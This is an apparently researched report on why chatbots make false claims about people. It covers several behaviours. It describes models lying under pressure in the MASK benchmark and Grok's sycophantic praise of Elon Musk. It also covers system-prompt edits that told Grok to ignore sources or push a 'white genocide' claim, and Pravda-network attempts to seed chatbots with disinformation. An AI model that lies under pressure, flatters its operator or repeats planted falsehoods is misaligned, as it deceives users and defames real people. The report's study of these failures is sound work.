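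GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers by majority vote. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also among the models least affected by instructions to be brief, but this result calls for some caution because they may have graded their own answers too generously. Any such bias would matter less when comparing the same model's answers to prompts in different tones. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in current models.

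### When a model contradicts its own neutral answer

A model that gives a false answer under pressure may not know the right one. To check for this, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks a model about the same fact with and without pressure. The test has more than 1,500 examples, each built around a statement that can be checked against a record, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020.

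A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation, such as writing a press statement, where a false claim would serve some purpose. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it calls for a yes-or-no answer. They call a consistent neutral answer the model's belief. If the answer under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. They separately record evasive answers and cases where the neutral answers disagree.

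Suppose a model's answer to a neutral question is that Varnholt left when her term ended, but the press release it writes for a rival gives a theft as the reason. MASK would count the claim in the press release as a lie. If the model had learned the rumour and gave the theft as the reason both times, MASK would count it as honest but inaccurate. This comparison is similar to the steering effect, but it tests for a change in the model's answer instead of starting with an answer known to be false.

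In the paper's main comparison of ten models, lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest under pressure. Teaching a model more facts about politicians is therefore unlikely, on its own, to stop it from writing false claims about them.

"Lie" is a strong word for this result, because the researchers built the intent to mislead into the situations rather than checking for it in each answer, and because some prompts ask for text aimed at people outside the conversation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure, which include continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods and generating disinformation on request. In another kind, the system prompt supplies the facts and encourages a false account of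 them, so the pressure comes from the operator, not the user.

MASK excludes disputed facts and prompts that offer supposed new evidence, because such evidence could reasonably change a model's answer. This makes the results easier to interpret but less applicable to contested public figures. Users who ask about an accusation often mention an article or a witness, and a model that takes this into account may be making a reasonable mistake. MASK's automated grading agreed with human labels on only 86% of the 150 examples checked.

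### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly ranked Musk above other famous people. Its posts on the social network X described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. On 20 November, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" for what he called "absurdly positive things about me".

Musk had given a similar explanation in July, after Grok praised Hitler. PolitiFact reported that he called the chatbot "too compliant to user prompts". Google has also blamed prompts for false outputs about the activist Robby Starbuck.

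Some users goaded Grok. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* describes users asking increasingly pointed questions after they noticed the pattern, and PC Gamer reports that people deliberately sought humiliating comparisons. Answers to such prompts are poor evidence of how Grok normally behaved.

But many of the questions were ordinary. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* quotes one that asked for a one-name answer to who was the single greatest person in modern history. Grok named Musk, although the question did not mention him, as MobileSyrup (2025) pointed out. The request for a short answer might have discouraged qualifications, but it gave no reason to choose Musk over anybody else. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that the behaviour began around the time of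 the Grok 4.1 update a few days earlier.

Figures from xAI offer limited support for Musk's explanation. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The rate of lying on MASK also rose, from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46. The new model was therefore easier to lead into agreement. But this kind of sycophancy means agreeing with a view the user has expressed, and a user who asks who the greatest person in history was hasn't expressed one.

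Other comparisons suggest a preference for Musk that did not depend on hostile questions:

- One user told Grok that Musk blamed population decline for the fall of Rome, and Grok agreed. When the user attributed the same view to Bill Gates, Grok disagreed. Gizmodo's report relies on screenshots, so chance could have affected either answer.
- A journalist at The Decoder ran a multiple-choice question about a favourite person ten times on many models. In The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, nearly every model chose Mahatma Gandhi over four technology executives, but Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 chose Musk every time. The older Grok 3 chose Gandhi.
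- When a reporter asked the private version of Grok to compare physiques, it favoured James, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025). The version on X favoured Musk, though nothing in the published system prompt clearly explained the difference.

Adversarial prompting plausibly explains the most absurd answers, but it does not explain the answers to plain questions well. The Decoder's repeated test is the strongest evidence because it used neutral wording and compared several models. Its results suggest that the cause was something that changed between Grok 3 and the newer models, and the difference between the private and public versions suggests that the setup on X also mattered.

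The available evidence doesn't show how often the version of Grok that ran on X that week praised Musk. Most of the praise was opinion, so a tester would count how often Grok ranked Musk first, not how often it made a false claim. Suppose Grok did so in 95 of 100 answers to goading questions. If it also did so in 90 of 100 answers to neutral ones, goading would add only five percentage points and Musk's explanation would fail. If the neutral figure were five, goading would add 90 points and Musk would be largely right. Swapping Musk's name for another executive's would show whether Grok flattered whoever the user mentioned or favoured Musk in particular.

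Users shared the funniest answers, so these rates can't be estimated from their screenshots. xAI also deleted many of the posts and, when Engadget asked why, replied, "Legacy Media Lies". The company could still settle much of the dispute by releasing its records of the original conversations, including the system prompt, any retrieved posts and the model version. It could also ask that version the same questions in neutral wording.

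## Claims that come from search results or the operator's instructions

Fetched web pages and the system prompt can each lead a model to a false claim that it would not otherwise have made.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

A typical chatbot with web access works in five steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
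3. The software fetches the highest-ranked pages and picks out passages that seem relevant.
4. The model receives those passages along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, follow much the same pattern. Search engines rank pages by signs of relevance and reputation, which are only rough guides to accuracy, and the model tends to treat the passages it receives as true.

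One page can therefore be enough to cause a false answer. Slocum and colleagues usually had to train a model on thousands of documents to implant a false claim, but Le Chat confirmed the false story about Chancellor Merz's plane based on a site that was a day old when it published the story.

Retrieval can also lead to false claims when every page is accurate. Suppose a bookkeeper named Erik Varnholt, unrelated to the invented mayor, went to prison for fraud.

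| Failure | Example | Does a fetched page make the false claim? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| False page fetched | A blog falsely reports that the mayor robbed the charity, and the chatbot repeats it | Yes | Rank better sources higher; correct or remove the page |
| Sound page misread | An article mentions both the mayor and the museum theft, and the chatbot makes her the thief | No | Check each claim in the answer against the passages |
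| Two people merged | An article reports that "Varnholt" went to prison, and the chatbot applies this to the mayor | No, the page is about somebody else | Match first names, ages and jobs before combining pages |

When a model misreads a search result, the false claim is strictly a fabrication, because no page contained it. But the error would not have happened without the search, and the victim has no false page to get taken down.

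Most of the American lawsuits over AI Overviews involve errors of this sort. *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the plaintiffs usually accuse the AI of composing the allegation itself, not of repeating inaccurate pages. Lawsuits are a skewed sample, though, because someone defamed by a web page can sue the page's publisher instead.

### Ashley MacIsaac and a man with the same surname

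In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a false claim in an AI Overview that he had been convicted of serious crimes. The First Nation later apologised. MacIsaac said he later learned that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*.

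News articles usually give a person's full name once and then use only the surname. If Google's software took a passage from the middle of an article about the other man, the passage may have contained only "MacIsaac", which the software could have matched to the fiddler because he is better known. This explanation is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. Its spokesperson said only that the company learns from cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", and did not identify the pages involved.

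If MacIsaac is right about the source, the articles may have been accurate, so correcting them would not have protected him. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the false summary no longer appears.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing that AI Overviews had a defective design. He ended the lawsuit on 29 July. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that the notice gave no reason and that no court had tested the claims.

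### Wolf River Electric and the sources Google cited

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, found an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. The company sued Google in March 2025, and its complaint, filed with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), goes through the four sources that Google cited for the claim:

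- A *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about solar customers and hidden fees does not report that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.
- A customer review on Angie's List does not mention a lawsuit by the attorney general.
- A 2022 announcement by the attorney general names ten parties to a real lawsuit, and Wolf River is not one of them.
- A KROC News article about that lawsuit never mentions Wolf River.

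The marketing news site PPC Land reports that none of the sources mentioned Wolf River, but the complaint alleges this only about the announcement and the KROC article. If the *Star Tribune* article did mention the company, the model could have combined one page that connected Wolf River with complaints about solar sales and another that connected solar sales with the attorney general.

The search itself may have contributed, because it contained the word "lawsuit". The web address in the complaint suggests that the person typed only "wolf river" and accepted Google's suggested ending. Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so customers who had heard the false claim may have searched for the lawsuit and made Google more likely to suggest it to others. Accepting the suggestion "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" led to another false summary, in which the attorney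 general had sued Wolf River and other solar lenders, although Wolf River doesn't lend money.

Google responded that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. But PPC Land reports that a search in November 2025 still produced the false claim.

In the latest reported ruling, on 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge decided only which court should hear the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026), so Wolf River's account of the sources remains an allegation.

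### Similar errors in Munich and Chicago

On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two related publishers in an AI Overview. The publishers had complained that a search for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced a summary accusing them of dishonest business practices. They said the summary had mixed in information about other companies with which they had no connection. According to PPC Land, the court found that none of the cited pages linked the publishers to those companies.

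The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that later summaries for the same search included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. This fits the publishers' explanation well. The order is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management.

James Keene, whose time as an FBI informant in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation in a federal court in Chicago. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. The series is about Keene's attempts to get a confession from a prisoner who really was serving life, so the model may have attributed that man's sentence to Keene. A judge let part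 of the case proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene added allegations that the false summaries had continued until at least late September. He has not proved his allegations.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin websites of the Pravda network translate and republish stories in bulk. In March 2025, McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez of NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. They warned that the publishers were "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with false stories in the hope that models would learn them in training or chatbots would find them through search.

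*LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation against another, that chatbots repeat false claims because of data voids. A data void is a subject on which searches find few reliable pages, so unreliable ones dominate. Suppose a chatbot reads the top five search results. If 200 reputable articles and 20 Pravda pages cover a false story about a president, all five will probably be reputable. If the only pages covering a false story about a village laboratory are three from Pravda, the chatbot will probably read all three.

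The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on one day in April 2025. They used four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in NewsGuard's three prompt styles | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on niche claims from Pravda sites |
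| Times each chatbot answered each prompt | 1 | 8 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two studies differ much less on links than on false answers. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that debunked a claim, which made up 48% of its total, so any such mistake must be in how it sorted particular answers. Alyukov and colleagues published their materials, but NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check its sorting.

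Lenient scoring on their part explains little of the gap. About ten answers linked to Pravda sites and presented the matter as "conflicting reports". Counting them all as false would raise the share of false answers only from 5% to about 7%.

The mix of prompts matters more, but it doesn't fully explain the difference either. NewsGuard's prompts included requests for false articles, while three of the 13 prompts in the later study concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. But even if all 21 false answers in that study had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 13% (21 out of 160). The rest of the difference must come from the choice of chatbots, the claims, the date and the scoring.

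Both samples contain many answers but cover few claims. The later study's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and repeated answers from three of the four chatbots agreed about 97% of the time on whether to support a false claim. Repeating the prompts therefore added little information about how the chatbots would handle other claims. NewsGuard's 450 answers similarly concern only 15 claims.

### Do data voids explain the false answers?

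The evidence for data voids comes mainly from the links. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to narrow prompts, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to prompts modelled on Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. No answers to prompts about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. This is good evidence that chatbots find Pravda pages when there is little else to find.

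It is weaker evidence about why the chatbots gave false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the links don't explain the other 17. The chatbots might have retrieved the claims from other sites, learned them in training, or followed the prompt.

Counting links also can't show whether grooming works through training. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if it did, Pravda links would appear in response to all kinds of prompts. But a model that learned a claim in training can repeat it without linking to anything, so the number of links mostly measures what the search engine found.

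The researchers doubt that the models made up the false claims, because they found no invented web addresses and several chatbots supported the same claims. Agreement between chatbots is evidence against random invention, but it is equally consistent with the chatbots having learned the claims from shared training text, which the researchers were trying to rule out.

Neither study included a run of the same questions with web search switched off, so neither shows whether the false claims came from training data or from search results. Testers could also use claims that first appeared after a model's training data ended, since those could not have come from training.

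Part of the disagreement is about intent. NewsGuard's definition of grooming includes getting false pages into search results, so a Pravda page that a chatbot finds in a data void could count as a success for the network. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates stories whether or not Western media cover them, and would concentrate on neglected subjects if it wanted to exploit data voids. That is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a publisher that floods the web with stories on every subject will also fill some voids without knowing where they are.

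Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to see such falsehoods, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. This is less reassuring for local politicians than for presidents, because almost any specific question about a town councillor concerns a poorly covered subject, and a hostile blog may be the only page with an answer.

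The researchers suggest that reputable news organisations could publish articles to fill known voids, and that search engines could pass a warning to the chatbot when a search finds few reliable pages. The warning could lead the chatbot to decline to answer, which chatbots now do much less often than they used to.

### More answers, and more false ones

In NewsGuard's yearly figures for ten leading chatbots, the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%, and the share that debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%.

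NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that once declined to discuss recent events because their training data had ended could now look them up, and sometimes found unreliable pages. This is plausible, but the models and the claims also changed during the year, and NewsGuard did not compare the same model with and without search.

Some of the increase would have occurred even if the chatbots' answers had not become less accurate. In 2024, the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 questions, and 18 of those answers were false, an error rate of 26%. If they had answered every question at that error rate, the total would have risen from 18% to 26%. By this simple calculation, about half of the 17-point increase came from declining less and half from a higher error rate. The questions that chatbots declined in 2024 may have been harder than the others, in which case declining less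 would explain more of the increase.

Whether the chatbots became worse overall depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes false answers. With one point added for a debunking and one subtracted for a false answer, the average score barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.30. With three points subtracted for a false answer, which suits false accusations better, the average fell from −0.03 to −0.40.

NewsGuard's average was just over 28% in January 2026, down from 35% in 2025 but well above the 2024 figure. The set of chatbots changed, so the fall may not mean that any particular chatbot improved.

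### Grok's system prompt

The clearest public examples of an operator's instructions affecting a chatbot's political answers come from xAI's Grok. When users asked Grok 3 in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation on X, its displayed reasoning revealed a system prompt instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking for approval. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

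This instruction told Grok to disregard part of the evidence, which would produce one-sided answers about any politician it covered. It didn't supply a false claim, but it could lead to one. If Grok had replied that no source accused either man of spreading misinformation, that would have been false, whether or not the accusations were justified.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke its internal policies, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of changes to them and have staff monitor the chatbot around the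 clock.

The pattern of replies supports xAI's explanation that the prompt was the cause. Users who posted about baseball had not steered Grok towards South Africa, and a falsehood learned in training would not suddenly appear in answers to unrelated questions. Some replies expressed doubt about the claim, as one might expect if an instruction to raise the subject conflicted with what the model had learned. Outsiders can't verify the rest of xAI's account, including whether the employee in either incident acted alone.

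In a third incident, in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. Musk first blamed users' prompts, but xAI later blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to software outside the language model. xAI said old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, had made the chatbot echo extremist posts on X. If so, the operator's instructions determined how strongly those posts influenced Grok.

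### What search logs and published prompts can reveal

A search log can show whether a false claim came from a web page. A useful log records the search queries, the passages the model received, and the time. If a passage contains the claim about the same person, retrieval is the likely cause. If the passage is about somebody with a similar name, the model probably confused the two people. If no passage contains the claim, the investigator should check whether the model misread a passage, learned the falsehood in training, or was steered toward it by a prompt.

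Users normally see only the links, which are a poor substitute. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers, and a chatbot may also retrieve pages it doesn't cite. Even if Wolf River is right about every source Google cited, the false claim could have come from a page that Google's software fetched but did not link to. Google's logs, if it kept them, could show whether it did, and whether the software fetched an article about the other man named MacIsaac. Anyone who finds a false claim should save the linked pages along with the answer, because both can change within days.

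Published system prompts are most useful with a dated history of changes. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident. In July, the history showed that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and had deleted that line after Grok praised Hitler. But xAI later blamed instructions that came from old code, so a published prompt may not include everything the model receives.

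Asking the chatbot for its instructions is less reliable, because it can make them up. Its answer is more credible if the same wording appears in many separate conversations, and even more credible if the company confirms it, as xAI did in February 2025.

A tester who knows the wording of an instruction can measure its effect by running the same model with and without the instruction, as with a leading question. If the false claim appears about as often either way, rewriting the system prompt will not fix the problem.

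## Testing for the cause by varying the question

Search logs and system prompts can help explain a false claim, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders can still repeat the question and change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the name or the model.

A tester can first rule out some causes by repeating the question with web search switched off and the system prompt left out. Many companies offer a programming interface that usually allows this. If the false claim disappears, a fetched page or the operator's instructions probably caused it, unless the interface runs a different version of the model. If the claim remains, the likely causes are a learned falsehood, a fabrication or steering. To tell these apart, the tester should start a new conversation for every question, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

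### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

The simplest test is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Different wordings can mean the same thing, as with "Her term ended" and "She had served her full term", so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

They drew ten answers to each question and had a language model compare them. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The semantic entropy of the answers is

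SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can use the share of answers in each group instead.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten times why Ilse Varnholt, the invented mayor, left the hospital charity. Five answers give the correct reason, that her term ended, while three give a theft and two give illness. The semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten answers gave different reasons, it would be 2.30. If all ten gave a theft, it would be zero, the same as if all ten were correct.

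Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary entropy, which counts every wording as a different answer, scored 0.69. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now several generations old.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the method can miss a false accusation if the question assumes the accusation is true. For example, the claim "40,000 euros went missing" could produce the question "How much money went missing?", which assumes that money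 went missing. The answers would then measure only the model's uncertainty about the amount.

Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy is not suited to consistent errors learned from training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on consistent errors of any origin. They sampled 15 answers to each question and separated errors that appeared in every answer from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, no better than chance.

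That result is close to true by definition, since an error that appears in every answer has an entropy of about zero. The effect of model size is more informative. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller ones did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that the repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they leave the cause open.

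Fabrications can look stable too. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication in the same answer than for the first fabrication in a run. Once a model has invented a theft, for example, it may produce a similar sum and culprit each time those details are resampled. A tester should therefore regenerate the whole answer, because resampling only the later details would leave the invented theft in place.

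### Small changes to the prompt

A model can keep the same overall accuracy while its answers to individual questions change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in several formats and measured the share of questions whose answers could change with the format. On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct each answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and their accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between formats. But the format could change the Llama 2 model's answers to 61% of the questions and the Llama 3 model's answers to 31%.

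The researchers also calculated a self-consistency score for each question, the probability that two randomly chosen formats produce the same answer. They called an answer persistent if the score was at least 0.8. For example, if a model blames Varnholt's departure on a theft in nine of ten formats, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so the score is 0.8.

Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, were persistent, while far more of the errors on Med-HALT varied. This would be expected if models had learned the misconceptions and were guessing on the medical questions. However, the researchers shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT but only the worked examples before the question for TruthfulQA. Shuffling the options may affect a model's answers more, which could explain part of the difference.

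Ganesh and colleagues then checked four common techniques for detecting hallucinations, all based on a model's uncertainty. On three tests, they compared each technique's average scores for persistent and varying answers, and for correct and incorrect ones. The scores differed significantly between persistent and varying answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six.

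The study concludes that the techniques detect consistency rather than correctness. That is fair for TruthfulQA, where none of the four techniques separated correct answers from incorrect ones, but too strong for the other two tests, where six of the eight comparisons found a difference. The study also left out newer detection methods and free-text answers. Still, anyone using such a detector to look for learned rumours should expect it to miss many of them.

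Web search makes the results of rewording a question harder to interpret. When Ganesh and colleagues gave the models retrieved documents, accuracy improved, but some previously persistent errors began to vary because different wordings of the same question led to different documents. A false claim that appears with only some wordings may therefore come from a page that only some of the searches found.

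### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues sort errors into types by rewording the question. Their re-elicitation test takes a question that a model has answered incorrectly and checks whether any equivalent version produces the correct answer.

The researchers wrote 30 rewordings of each question and combined them with different instructions and five settings for randomness. The rewordings could not contain hints. "What was the reason for Varnholt's departure from the charity?" would qualify, but "Did Varnholt leave because her term ended?" would not, because it supplies the answer. They also confirmed that, on average, the rewordings barely changed the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

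Each question then gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the correct answer, but the model expresses doubt or declines to answer at least once.
- **Confabulation:** every version produces a wrong answer without any expression of doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know it was Noah's ark. "Confabulation" is more confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for questions that a model gets wrong in every version.

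About ten rewordings were enough, since the labels based on ten agreed well with those based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The labels were also fairly stable across randomness settings. Llama's labels matched 85% of the time, even though the wording of its answers matched only 34% of the time. The number of confabulations is still an upper limit, because another rewording might produce a correct answer, which later rewordings can't undo.

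The researchers labelled trivia questions for two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. The table shows how common each label was and how the methods that rely on a model's uncertainty performed. "Doubt invited" means one of the instructions told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

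| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, doubt invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed by detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed by detectors, doubt invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, doubt invited | 2% | 30% | Under 1% |

The results for correction are the clearest. Uncertainty-based methods corrected nearly a third of the semantic illusions they detected but almost none of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The results for detection are less certain because they varied widely between methods. When the researchers invited doubt, the detectors missed 50% of confabulations on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

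Rewording the question usually doesn't correct a semantic illusion. In the typical case, only 17% of the rewordings led Gemma to the correct answer, and 13% led Llama to it. A user who rephrased the question once or twice would probably still get a wrong answer.

### Why a confabulation can have different causes

Suppose one chatbot learned from hundreds of articles that Varnholt left over a theft, while another learned nothing about her departure and guesses. If both answer the original question and all ten rewordings incorrectly, without expressing doubt, both errors count as confabulations, even though the first is a learned falsehood and the second is a fabrication.

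Kim and colleagues say that a confabulation probably means the model lacks the relevant knowledge or can't reach it, and that correcting the error will probably require outside knowledge or retraining. That may be true of both chatbots, but a learned falsehood and a fabrication still need different remedies.

Checking whether the wrong answers agree can help distinguish a learned falsehood from a guess, although the label doesn't take agreement into account. Agreement makes a learned falsehood more likely but doesn't rule out a stereotyped guess.

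Inviting doubt may also help identify the cause. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it turned most of the confabulations into expressed uncertainty, and a model would probably admit a gap in its knowledge more readily than it would doubt a rumour it had learned. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that training a model to decline worked less well on errors driven by learned associations. But Kim and colleagues did not trace their errors back to training text, so their results don't show whether the remaining 4% were learned falsehoods.

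The label "semantic illusion" can also cover several causes. A model that learned both the rumour and the true account may answer some versions of the question correctly. A model that guesses can do the same, especially when there are only two possible answers. If it answers yes or no at random to "Was there a theft at the charity?", it has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten rewordings. The test therefore works much better with open questions.

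Faithfully rewording a leading question also keeps its false premise, such as the theft assumed in "How much did Varnholt steal?" If a chatbot named a sum each time, the tester would label its answers "confabulation", even if it gave the correct reason for her departure when asked neutrally. To detect steering, the tester has to remove the premise, as in the comparison with a neutral prompt.

### Prompt sensitivity and model variability

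*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, a 2025 paper in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes two scores for separating errors due to prompts from errors due to models. Prompt sensitivity measures how much one model's error rate varies between n styles of prompt:

PS = (1/n) × Σ |H(i) − H_avg|

where H(i) is the error rate with prompt style i and H_avg is the model's average error rate. Model variability uses the same calculation for m models that all receive the same prompt:

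MV = (1/m) × Σ |H(j) − H_avg|

where H(j) is model j's error rate and H_avg is now the average across the models.

Suppose a chatbot makes false claims in 10% of its answers to each of four prompt styles and in 60% of its answers to a fifth. The average is 20%, and the prompt sensitivity is (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 40)/5, or 16 percentage points. This score correctly shows that the prompt matters, but not which prompt caused the problem or whether the wording was vague or contained a false premise. One of the paper's five styles mentions "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", so the score combines the effects of ordinary format changes and steering.

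The paper attributes a model's errors mainly to prompts if prompt sensitivity is high and model variability is low, and mainly to the model if the reverse is true. If both are low, it treats the errors as noise. This would misclassify a rumour that many models learned from their training data. If every model repeated the rumour in 60% of its answers to every style of prompt, both scores would be zero.

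The paper also treats errors that several models share as a sign that the prompt caused them. The prompt is one possible cause, but models often share training text too, which could produce the same errors.

The published classifications have other problems. The formula for model variability gives one score for a group of models, but the paper reports a score for each model without explaining how these were calculated. The boundaries between high and low scores are the medians of the five models tested, so a model's category depends on which others are in the study. Mistral 7B falls below both boundaries, but the paper classes its errors as having mixed causes rather than as noise.

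Prompt sensitivity is a reasonable summary of how much an average error rate depends on prompt style, but it can't identify the cause of a particular claim about a politician. Ganesh and colleagues found that an average can stay the same while individual answers change.

### Swapping the name

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the person, as Google has suggested doing with Senator Blackburn's name. This shows whether the false claim is tied to that person or whether the chatbot would make it about almost anyone.

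The choice of replacement depends on what the tester wants to find out:

| Replacement | If the false claim also appears for the new name | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Similar politician from another party | The claim probably isn't specific to the person or party | The cause may be the original person, the party or some other difference |
| Little-known politician | The model may be guessing from the person's job | The model may have learned the claim, or may decline to answer about unfamiliar people |
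| Invented politician | The model must be fabricating the claim or following the prompt | The model may simply have recognised that it doesn't know the name |

An invented name is useful because no article can have made the accusation. The tester should check that the name doesn't belong to a real person and isn't close to a famous one, since models can treat a slight misspelling as a reference to the famous person.

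Comparing a famous politician with an invented one can still mislead. Brzezinka's experiments suggest that models decline less often when a name seems familiar. A chatbot might therefore fabricate an arrest for a well-known senator but answer "I don't know" about an invented one. The difference would look like evidence that the model had learned a falsehood, even if it had learned only the senator's name. A real politician who is equally well known makes a better comparison.

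A single swap can't show political bias. That takes many pairs of closely matched politicians, with the names swapped in both directions.

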